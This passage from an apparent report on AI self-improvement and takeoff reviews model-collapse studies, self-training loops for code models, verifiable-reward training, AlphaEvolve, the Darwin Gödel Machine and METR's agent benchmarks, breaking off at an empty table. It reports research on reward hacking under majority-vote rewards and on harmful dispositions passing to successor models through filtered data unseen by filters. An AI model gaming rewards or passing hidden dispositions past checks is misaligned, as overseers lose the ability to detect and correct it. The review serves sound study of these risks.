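The method can forecast the risk to a category only if somebody has already chosen to watch it. A language model has far more rare categories than anyone could list, so choosing what to watch would be a large part of the problem. The method also assumes that models respond to the same mixture in the same way in every round. The researchers checked this assumption on simple two-dimensional data with ten kinds of generator. For nine, the forecasts were off by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. The tenth drifted further from the real data each round, and its forecasts were off by 16 points.

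### Eight meanings of "collapse"

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern the average error on real data: a catastrophic rise (often without a definition of "catastrophic"), a rise without limit, or any rise above the error of a model trained only on real data. Four concern the model's output: almost all variety disappears, the tails of the distribution vanish, whole categories disappear or merge, or the model generates things that never occur in real data. The eighth is a change in the scaling law, so that additional data help less than expected.

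Researchers who agree about a result can still disagree about whether it shows collapse. When Alemohammad and colleagues kept a fixed set of real faces in the training data, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that collapse is avoidable, because the error had stopped rising.

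The Wikipedia experiment is ambiguous in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the perplexity reported in an early version of the paper rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. Perplexity didn't grow without limit, but the later models produced strange text that the first would never have written.

| Experiment | Higher error than the first model? | Error still rising at the end? | Variety lost? |
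|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, no original data kept | Yes | No | Yes |
| StyleGAN2 faces, fixed real data kept | Yes | No | Yes |
| CelebA faces, accumulation | Yes | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| TinyStories, accumulation | No | No | Unclear from the sample stories |

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that the most alarming results come from unrealistic conditions. They, too, regard accumulating data as more realistic than replacing it, and they point out that leading companies already have text collected before AI-written material was common. The companies have also become better at filtering data, and they train each new model on more of it. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error.

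The argument is persuasive on replacement, but their judgement of which experiments are realistic isn't independent, because Schaeffer and Kazdan also led the research on fixed-size samples, and Schaeffer helped write the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

They also argue that collapse would take far too long to matter. If a model is a table of frequencies, the number of generations before only one item is left grows in proportion to the amount of data. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing any effect. But this calculation leaves out systematic errors, and many rare items would disappear long before only one was left.

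Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare data and even some whole categories, but say that nobody knows how many or how quickly. They therefore disagree with Shumailov and colleagues mostly about whether models will become useless.

Stronger claims are still common. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that model collapse is generally considered irreversible. That may be true of a model that can learn only from its own output, but a developer who has kept the original data can use it to train a new model.

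### Why a stable average may not be enough

An average over a whole test gives little weight to rare cases. Suppose 1 per cent of the tokens in a test concern rare topics, and a new model gives each of them half the probability that the old model did. If nothing else changes, the perplexity rises from 34 to only about 34.2. Researchers could easily mistake that for random variation, even though the model has become much worse on those topics.

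*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) criticises another kind of average, taken over many repetitions of the whole training process. A company can afford to train only one sequence of large models, so it cares about what will probably happen in that sequence. In the bell-curve example, the average variance stayed constant even though almost every run collapsed. The paper therefore defines collapse by the probability that a model ends up far from the truth. *Context Collapse* (2026) also argues that what happens in almost every run is more informative than the average.

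Both points are good reasons to measure more than average error, but they don't show that accumulation fails to protect rare cases. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work connecting the other definitions of collapse to the way data accumulate, so the question was open in early 2025. The missing glasses in the CelebA experiment suggest that variety can decline under accumulation, but the experiment used only one type of image generator and one dataset.

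Xie and Hu list warning signs that developers could watch for. The model performs worse on rare names and topics, the most common tokens become even more probable, and the number of different phrases falls.

A loss of rare knowledge could matter for a hard takeoff even if a model remained good at ordinary tasks. An AI researcher sometimes needs to use an obscure method or recognise an unusual bug, and unusual ideas may be the ones that lead to a better algorithm. None of these experiments tested whether later generations of models became worse at research.

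### How these tests differ from training a leading model

Most of the experiments used the models' output with little filtering. Companies discard much of their text before training, so in this respect the tests were harsher than normal practice. But filtering could create a problem that the tests didn't have if it systematically removed unusual but correct text.

The models were also small, especially in the pretraining tests. The largest language model that Gerstgrasser et al. pretrained had 125 million parameters. Llama 3 trained on about 32,000 times as many tokens as TinyStories contains. The Gemma models were much larger, but Kazdan et al. only fine-tuned them. These results can't simply be scaled up, because more data would reduce sampling noise but not systematic bias.

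Five or ten generations are enough to reveal rapid collapse, but a slow decline can go unnoticed. If a model lost 1 per cent of its remaining variety each generation, it would still have about 90 per cent after ten generations and 37 per cent after a hundred. A hundred generations would take a century at one new model a year, but about two years if a takeoff shortened the cycle to a week.

The most important difference from recursive self-improvement is that the successors in these experiments weren't designed to be better than their predecessors. Every model in a sequence had the same size and essentially the same training method, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the data. In recursive self-improvement, the new model would also benefit from better algorithms, and those gains might be larger than the losses from training on generated data. Researchers could test this by training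 two successors with the same improved algorithm, one on human data and the other on a mixture that includes their predecessor's output, and comparing both with the predecessor on AI research tasks.

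## Experiments on training with model-written code and checked answers

The experiments on stories and faces tested how well a model could still imitate its original data. A takeoff depends more on whether a model that trains on its own work gets better or worse at the skills used in AI research. Programming is the easiest of these skills to measure, because a computer can run a program to test whether it works. In some experiments, code models lost most of their ability within five rounds of training on their own programs, while in others they were still improving when the experiment ended.

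### Five rounds of a model's own programs

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) is the closest test of both claims together. AI systems write some of the code in public repositories and increasingly review it too, so future code models may learn from programs that no person has checked. To imitate this, the researchers used four open code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs in response to a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. The main runs added no human-written code to the training data.

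The researchers compared five ways of selecting the programs. One run had no filter, and two used external checks. The first check required a program to compile as valid Python, and the second required it to be at least 50 tokens long and not too repetitive. The other two runs used self-checks, in which the model wrote 20,000 programs and a quarter were kept based on the model's own probabilities. One kept the programs with the lowest perplexity, meaning those whose tokens the model gave the highest average probability. The other kept those for which the model gave the label "good" the highest probability relative to "bad".

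The table shows the percentage of the short Python exercises in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ that each model solved before the first round and after the fifth.

| Model and test | Start | No filter | Compiles | Length and repetition | Self-check: perplexity | Self-check: "good" or "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
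| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

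Each of the 40 final scores is below its starting score. Qwen2.5-Coder began as the best of the four models and lost the most. On HumanEval+ it fell from 37.2 per cent to 4.3 without a filter, 9.8 with the compile check and 12.2 with the "good" or "bad" self-check. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems, it fell from 23.8 per cent to below 1 per cent whichever filter the researchers used.

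The experiment tests only how model-written programs affect later models as training data. The software that trained the next round included none of these programs, so the models could not have benefited from a better optimiser or a faster kernel.

### When a self-check equals no check

Song and colleagues also proved a theorem about self-checks. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the probability that the filter accepts it. The share of c in the accepted data is then

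q(c) = p(c) r(c) / Z

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. If the filter accepts every program the model writes with the same probability κ, then Z is also κ. The two cancel, leaving q(c) = p(c), so the next round trains on the same distribution as it would without a filter.

The effect is the same as keeping programs at random. A model that reviews its own work may drift in this direction, because the way it judges code changes along with the code it writes.

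The theorem is correct, but it also applies to external checks. By the fifth round of Qwen2.5-Coder's loop with the compile check, about 90 per cent of new programs compiled, so that check had also come close to accepting everything. The self-checks in the experiment always kept a quarter of the programs, so they could never accept everything. They would be equivalent to no filtering only if their rankings were unrelated to quality. Song and colleagues report that the "good" ratings rose while the models got worse, but a model can rate all its programs more highly and still rank them usefully.

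The programs that Qwen2.5-Coder's self-check selected are better evidence that the check was weak. In the fifth round, 32 per cent of them ran successfully, compared with 33 per cent in the unfiltered loop and 90 per cent with the compile check.

A second result gives conditions under which an AI reviewer would be safe. Suppose a trusted outside reviewer would accept at least half of a model's programs, and the AI reviewer's acceptance probability is always within 5 percentage points of the trusted reviewer's. The two sets of accepted programs can then differ by at most 10 per cent. If the trusted reviewer would accept only a tenth of the programs, the same 5-point error allows a difference of up to 50 per cent. An AI reviewer therefore has to be more accurate when good programs are rare, as they are after a model has begun to deteriorate.

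### Why the ranking of filters is unreliable

Song and colleagues conclude that a stable loop needs external checks, but their scores don't support this well. On HumanEval+, the "good" or "bad" self-check gave the highest final score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, neither self-check gave the highest final score for any model, but two of the models did best with no filter. Song and colleagues acknowledge that no single filter was best everywhere.

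Many of the differences are also small enough to be chance. The paper describes 200 attempts at each exercise, but every HumanEval+ score it lists by round corresponds to a whole number of exercises out of 164. This suggests one attempt per exercise, since an average over 200 attempts would almost never produce that pattern. If the scores come from single attempts, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 61 exercises at the start, 16 after five rounds with the compile check and 20 after five rounds with the self-check. Chance alone would typically move a score near 16 or 20 by about four exercises. The unfiltered model was ahead of the self-checked one after the fourth round, 21 to 14, but behind it after the fifth, 7 to 20.

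In another test, the researchers randomly reversed some of an external check's decisions. With no reversals, the model kept 23 per cent of its starting HumanEval score after five rounds. It kept only 4 per cent when 5 per cent of decisions were reversed, but 26 per cent when 20 per cent were reversed. The researchers take this to mean that the loop is sensitive to errors in the check. But they report only one run for each setting, so the results could equally mean that single runs vary a great deal.

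The overall decline is still far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. With the compile check, Qwen2.5-Coder's score on MBPP+ fell from 58.2 to 4.5 per cent after a single round, then partly recovered to 12.7 by the fifth. Errors that build up over many rounds can't explain a loss in the first one. The training procedure itself may have damaged the models, for instance by making them overfit a narrow set of prompts. Researchers could test this by training the same models for the same number of steps on 5,000 human-written programs.

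The external checks were also weak, because they tested only the form of a program. The experiment did not run the programs and test their results, which is the kind of check software companies rely on.

The loop also differs from normal practice in using no human data, although a side experiment suggests that adding a little wouldn't have helped. Song and colleagues ran the same loop with fresh, verified examples as 5 per cent of the training data in each round. The model kept 18 per cent of its starting score, compared with 25 per cent without them. In the simple mixing calculation from the discussion of outside data, a 5 per cent share removes only about 23 per cent of the discrepancy in five rounds, so a large benefit would have been surprising.

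### One round without any check

Training on unchecked code doesn't always do harm. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had six models each write one solution per problem for about 10,000 contest problems. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then trained each model once on its own remaining solutions, right or wrong. All six improved on LiveCodeBench, by 2 to 13 percentage points. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained the most, rising from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent.

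Their explanation is based on two kinds of choice in a program. When a line needs a particular variable name, only one token is right, and nearly all the other tokens to which the model gives a small probability are mistakes. When the model chooses an algorithm, several continuations may be good. A low sampling temperature prevents mistakes in the variable name but also reduces the variety of algorithms, while a high temperature allows more variety but also more mistakes. The researchers excluded the least likely tokens at each step when generating the training solutions. Training on these solutions made the models less likely to choose a wrong token where only one was right, while preserving most of the useful choices elsewhere. Adjusting the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct did not achieve this, and its score stayed between 41.3 and 43.5 per cent at every temperature they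 tried.

Cutting off unlikely values made the bell curve collapse so quickly in the mathematical example. In this experiment, removing data helped because much of what the researchers removed was wrong. Variety mostly survived too. For the same model, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded rose from 53.5 to 71.6 per cent, a larger increase than in the score for a single attempt.

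The gains probably came from making better use of what the models already knew. Zhang and colleagues say that code models have abilities that ordinary sampling doesn't bring out. Those abilities are limited, so the gains from drawing them out must end at some point. Zhang and colleagues trained only once, and Chen and colleagues consider it an open question where gains without a verifier stop.

Models can also improve for a while by training on answers they have checked themselves. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models wrote several answers to each question, checked them in stages using prompts, and trained on those they accepted. They improved in mathematics, science and programming without reference solutions or feedback from tools. But the researchers warn that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

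### Loops that test whether the program works

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, ran a loop much like the one that failed, but with stricter checks. They had Qwen3-14B write complete computer games from short descriptions. They first trained the model on 111 reference projects. The model then wrote eight new projects for each training description, and the researchers kept those that started in the game engine without an error. They added these to the reference projects and trained again from the original model rather than the latest one.

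On 25 descriptions from four genres that the model hadn't trained on, the share of projects that started without an error rose from 8.8 per cent to 13.6 per cent after one round, 30.9 per cent after two and 42.2 per cent after three. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results.

To see what the check contributed, the researchers replaced it with a weaker one that only opened the project and ignored errors in its scripts. This check accepted 887 of 888 projects, most of them broken. After one round of training on the same number of accepted projects, the model succeeded in 8.6 per cent of cases, about the same as before. Training on extra copies of the reference projects made the model slightly worse, so the gain with the original check didn't come just from more training data.

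A game can start without following its description, so the researchers had an AI judge, which played no part in training, count the projects that did both. The number rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100, but among the projects that started, the share that followed the description fell from roughly 57 per cent to 34 per cent. In the last round, the share of projects that started rose by 11 percentage points, while the share that did both rose by only 2.

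Zhou and colleagues then tested filtering programs for correctness, using contest problems from the APPS collection and the smaller Qwen3-4B. One round of training on only the programs that passed every hidden test raised the score on new problems from 20.4 to 25.5 per cent. Training on programs that passed at least half of the tests, but not all, raised it by about 2 percentage points. Training on programs that had valid syntax but failed at least one test left the score unchanged and reduced the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed.

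The researchers also mixed correct and incorrect programs in known proportions. The gain was almost exactly proportional to the share that was correct: 7.4 percentage points when all the programs were correct, 3.6 when half were, and 1.9 when a quarter were. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a loop can work with an imperfect check, but each mistake the check lets through reduces the gain.

Rejecting correct programs did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. When the researchers hid three-quarters of the correct solutions to each problem but kept the total number of examples the same, the score hardly changed. Replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with wrong ones lowered it by 1.6 points. A developer who can generate plenty of programs can therefore use a very strict check, even if it rejects many correct ones.

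Using more computing power to generate programs didn't make up for a poor check either. With the strict check, writing 32 programs per problem instead of 8 added 1.6 points to the final score. With the check that required passing only half the tests, it added 0.3 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The strict check with 8 programs beat the weaker one with 32. In a takeoff, AI systems could generate vast numbers of programs, but the benefit would depend on how well a check could separate the good ones from the bad.

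### Learning from results instead of copying

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), which predates today's language models, is the best-known example of a system that improves by training on its own data. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after about four hours of training on a huge number of specialised chips. It trained on its recent games and dropped older ones, so in the terms of the model-collapse experiments, it replaced its data.

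AlphaZero improved despite training on its own games because it searched before each move. It ran 800 simulations of how play might continue, which usually led to a better move than its neural network's first guess. The network then learned to predict the move the search had chosen, so it imitated an improved version of itself. It also learned to predict the winner, which the rules of the game determined without error. Few tasks outside games have such complete rules or such quick results.

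Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies part of this idea to language models. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and an automatic checker scores each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer or running its code against tests. Training then favours the attempts that score above the group's average. It also makes attempts similar to the bad ones rarer, as long as the checker scores them correctly, whereas in the loops described so far, a bad program that got past the filter became an example to imitate.

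The Chinese company DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-R1 (2025) describes an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned by this method without first studying any worked solutions. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Song and colleagues note that the finished model reached the 96th percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site. But R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages, which the check on the final answer did not prevent. DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples to fix these problems.

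Rejecting good work can disrupt training when a check provides the reward, although it did almost no harm when a check was used as a filter. Zhou and colleagues compared two faulty checks during reinforcement learning, one that rejected a quarter of the right attempts and one that accepted a quarter of the wrong ones. The first check pushed the model away from solutions that worked. During training, 61 per cent of its attempts were actually right, compared with 70 per cent for a model trained with an accurate check. It also scored about 2 points lower on new problems than the model trained with the second check, but that difference could be due to chance.

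### Systems that set their own problems

Training with checked answers still requires a supply of problems, and in *Absolute Zero* (2025) a single language model both writes and solves them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The system uses the program, input and output to make three types of exercise: predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. It rejects any program that has invalid syntax, does something unsafe or gives different results when run twice. A computer can check answers to the remaining exercises by running code, without relying on the model's judgment.

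The model gets no reward for setting exercises that it never solves or always solves. In reinforcement learning of the kind just described, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores. If a model attempts a problem eight times, with a 50 per cent chance of being right each time, the chance that all eight attempts have the same result is less than 1 per cent. That chance rises to 66 per cent if the model is right 95 per cent of the time, and to 92 per cent if it is right 1 per cent of the time. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the model learned nothing from almost half of the groups, even with an accurate check.

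R-Zero (2025) similarly uses two copies of a language model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger learns to pose problems that are just hard enough for the solver. The problems are mathematical questions rather than programs, so R-Zero can't run them to get the answers, and it takes the solver's most frequent answer as correct. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

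Chen and colleagues report that such self-play works remarkably well where a program can verify the results. It is also unstable. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara and Cisco separated the effects of two controls, the gate that filters which of the model's own tasks enter training and the reward for solving them. Training stayed stable with a strict gate under every reward they tried, even one that measured only whether the solver's answers agreed with one another, but collapsed under all of them when the gate was removed.

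They also found that giving the task-setter access to the true answers sped up the collapse when the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself. With that access, the task-setter concentrated on clean tasks, where the solver settled more quickly on consistent but wrong answers.

### Where the gains level off

A model that checks its own answers can improve only if it is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Researchers call this difference in ability the generation-verification gap. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are right, but 55 per cent of the answers it accepts are right. The gap is 15 percentage points, and training on the accepted answers could raise the model's accuracy to about 55 per cent. To improve again, it must still distinguish its remaining wrong answers from its right ones.

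Yuda Song and others measured this gap in *Mind the Gap* (2025). It was generally larger in models with more pretraining, but it shrank to almost nothing within a few rounds of self-training. It was also largely absent for factual questions, where a model that can't produce the right answer usually can't recognise it either. A more capable model may therefore get more out of checking its own work, which would favour a takeoff, but for each model the benefit soon runs out unless something new is added to the training loop.

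External tests remove that limit, but the gains can still shrink. Zhou and colleagues' second round with APPS problems produced a gain of 2.6 percentage points, about half as much as the first. The chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose by about 5 points in the first round and by little more than 1 in the second. Two rounds are too few to show where the gains would stop, and in the games experiment a smaller model gained more in the third round than in the first two combined.

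Loss of variety is a common cause of levelling off. Training rewards whichever solutions work most often, so a model may stop trying approaches that succeed only occasionally. In 2025, Yang Yue and others found that models trained with verifiable rewards did better than the original models when allowed one attempt, but that the originals solved more problems when allowed hundreds of attempts. Training had made existing solutions more reliable without extending the range of problems the models could solve. Zhou and colleagues saw no such reversal with up to 32 attempts, but they cite a study by Igor Strozzi in which training on an artificial task with a perfect verifier only amplified existing abilities. This loss could matter a great deal for AI research, because a new algorithm needs to be found only once.

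Majority votes are the easiest reward to exploit. If 30 per cent of a model's answers to a problem are right and 40 per cent share the same mistake, a vote rewards the mistake and training makes it more common. A model can get the maximum reward by always giving the same answer, even if it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that rewards of this type show early promise but lead to reward hacking and collapse when training continues for long. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem, found by Tan and others, in which rewards tied to a model's confidence reinforce the mistakes it is most confident in.

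Accurate rewards don't guarantee stability either. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lin on reinforcement learning for code in which the success rate rose and then collapsed within a single run, even though the tests were sound. Sometimes it fell almost to zero. Common methods for keeping a model close to its earlier state didn't prevent the collapse. Developers can stop such a run and return to a saved copy, so a collapse may delay them without damaging the next model.

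A filter may also miss traits that leave no visible sign in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and others told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything else and trained a second copy of the original model on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose owls about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. A harmful disposition also passed through filtered numbers, code and written reasoning. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. The researchers proved that if two models start with the same parameters, a small training step on one model's output moves the other closer to it, whatever the output is about. Testing whether a program works would therefore not stop a model from passing on its dispositions to a successor built from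 the same base.

### What separates improvement from decline

Every one of these loops used model-written data, so that alone can't explain why their results differed. The two multi-round experiments with code suggest that keeping original data and restarting from the original model protect a model against decline, while an accurate check makes it better. When Zhou and colleagues used a check that accepted nearly everything, their model stopped improving but didn't get noticeably worse. They had kept the reference projects and gone back to the original model for each round of training. Song and colleagues also used weak checks, but they kept no human code in their main runs and continued from the damaged model each time, and their models lost most of their ability.

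This comparison is only suggestive because the models, tasks and training settings differ. A direct test would repeat the five rounds with full correctness tests, with and without human code, and with several random seeds for each combination.

AlphaZero needed no original data because the rules of the game always supplied a correct result and search kept producing better moves to learn from. Code models get reliable results only on the part of the task that tests cover. In the games experiment, projects became much more likely to start, but those that started became less likely to match their descriptions. Training in this kind of loop can therefore steadily improve test results while the quality that the tests don't measure stagnates or falls.

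## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Besides producing training data, AI systems can find faster algorithms, rewrite the software around a model, or plan and run experiments. Most tests of such work use agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs, without a person approving each one. Agents do best when a computer can score every attempt within minutes. They have improved only slightly on code that people had already spent two years optimising. In a detailed test of open-ended research, experts rejected both papers that agents wrote.

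### AlphaEvolve: a search for better programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to search for better programs. A person first supplies instructions, a working program to start from, and an evaluator, a program that scores other programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes four steps that the system then repeats. It puts some earlier programs in a prompt. A language model proposes changes to the code. A computer compiles and runs the new program, and the evaluator scores it. If the program is correct and scores well, the system adds it to the database it uses for later prompts.

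The database holds more than the current best program. The system can evolve several separate populations, or keep good programs of different lengths and complexity, so that it doesn't discard an approach that might lead to a better program later.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made an important kernel in Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's programs, so the system helped to train its own successors, which is a real but small case of recursive self-improvement. These figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5 per cent. METR (2026) cites two estimates that training a small language model has become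 about 1.6 to 1.7 times as efficient each year. At that pace, a 1 per cent saving equals about a week of ordinary progress.

Elsewhere in Google's systems, a better scheduling rule recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources, and a circuit change removed unnecessary parts from one of its AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds that the system is now a regular tool in chip design. In two days, it found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of data), work that had previously taken people months. That saving in expert time may matter more than the 1 per cent, though these are the company's own figures and come without a controlled comparison.

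AlphaEvolve improves programs, but it leaves the language model, the evaluator and the goal as they were. It also needs quick tests. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that each evaluation has a fixed time budget, so total evaluation time grows in proportion to the number of language model calls. One machine can try 1,440 programs a day if each test takes a minute, but only about 50 a year if each test is a week-long training run.

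People also have to check whether a better score means a better program. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The search closed about half the gap between a basic probe's error and the best possible result. The researchers first designed the test, ran a small search, and worked out why results on held-out data lagged behind the score that AlphaEvolve was optimising. Then they ran a larger search.

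### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits its own code

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the resulting agent on programming tasks. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. High-scoring agents with few offspring are the most likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has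 some chance of being picked.

The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs, and a step for reviewing proposed solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions of the system. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so improvements in programming couldn't help with later modifications. In the other, the system always built on its latest agent. Both did worse than the full system. The first comparison is evidence of a feedback loop, in which agents that were better at programming made better modifications. The second resembles the comparison between replacing and accumulating training data, since a bad change does more lasting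 harm when no earlier version is kept.

The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench runs, never changed, so model collapse couldn't occur, but neither could the agents gain any ability that required new training. The archive, the rule for choosing parents and the tests also stayed fixed. Ord expects this kind of fast loop to run out of improvements soon, although 80 rounds are too few to show where the limit lies.

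The design also assumes that an agent with a higher programming score is better at improving agents, but an agent might score well and still produce poor offspring. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that instead guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

### METR's time horizons

METR has a more general measure of how much work an AI system can do alone. It compares AI systems with skilled people on tasks of different lengths. A system's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. The system's own working time can be different, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or fail after ten hours.

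Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites horizons of about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The doubling time has recently been about four months, down from seven. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks can measure.

This is strong evidence of rapid progress on tasks like METR's, but weaker evidence about the speed of AI research, partly because each task is scored only as a success or a failure. METR (2026) also notes that the method doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend on computing. This omission hardly matters when agents cost far less than people, but a great deal when an agent could keep improving its answer by spending as much as a researcher's salary.

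### Speeding up code that trains a model

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

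A 4-fold gain is two doublings, and a 52-fold gain is nearly six. The human figure covers at most one working day, so it doesn't show how far a person would get in a week. Anthropic also warns against treating the gain as a speed-up of real training, and says it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Code must waste at least 98 per cent of its running time for the removal of that waste to make it 50 times as fast.

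The NanoGPT speedrun starts with much less waste. In this public contest, people train a language model with 124 million parameters to a set level of error as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2, a 33-fold speed-up. Some of their ideas also worked at a far larger scale. Muon, an optimiser from the third record, was later used in training the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

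METR examined the first 77 records and found four that the contest credited jointly to an AI system and a person. One of the systems discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judged that none of the four contained a deep idea, but neither did most recent human records. The contest doesn't list failed attempts, so four successes are weak evidence of how productive the systems were.

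### What one per cent costs

METR then compared agents and people by cost. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records had taken about 142 hours in total. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. The six records produced a combined speed-up of 9.8 per cent, so each 1 per cent took about 14 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from the code and discussion. The model's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' own, so METR raised all of the model's estimates to correct for this. This gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

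Six AI models then worked alone, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each had five days, up to $10,000 to spend and 32 H100 chips. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured the final programs again.

METR expresses these results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300, compared with roughly $250,000 worth of human work on the contest so far. They depend strongly on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon drops from $3,300 to $120 if a person can achieve a 1 per cent speed-up for $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if that speed-up costs $10,000.

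Running the agent twice does not double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some types of improvement and find these quickly, so more runs of the same agent mostly search for improvements it has already found. This matters for growth models that treat more AI researchers as more research labour. If METR is right, thousands of copies of one model add less than the same number of people with different ideas.

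Another result from the contest is evidence for a takeoff. As the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, the human effort needed for each further 1 per cent improvement hardly changed. In Jones's equation, this means β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, was close to zero. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), the effort needed for a 1 per cent gain rises in proportion to A^β. At the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, where β is 1, that effort would have doubled over this range. The nearly constant effort therefore suggests that returns to research were well above the threshold.

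The evidence that each further speedup takes the same amount of work is weak, though. It relies largely on rough estimates of hours worked from a language model, and METR didn't count the time spent on papers that supplied some of the ideas. It also covers only one doubling of speed on one small model, and METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

### Newer models on a related contest

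The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Those models were tested on a related task, where the aim is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible by changing only the optimiser. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs with 18 models. The table shows the best confirmed result for some of these models, and how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each closed.

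| Model | Training steps | Share of the gap closed |
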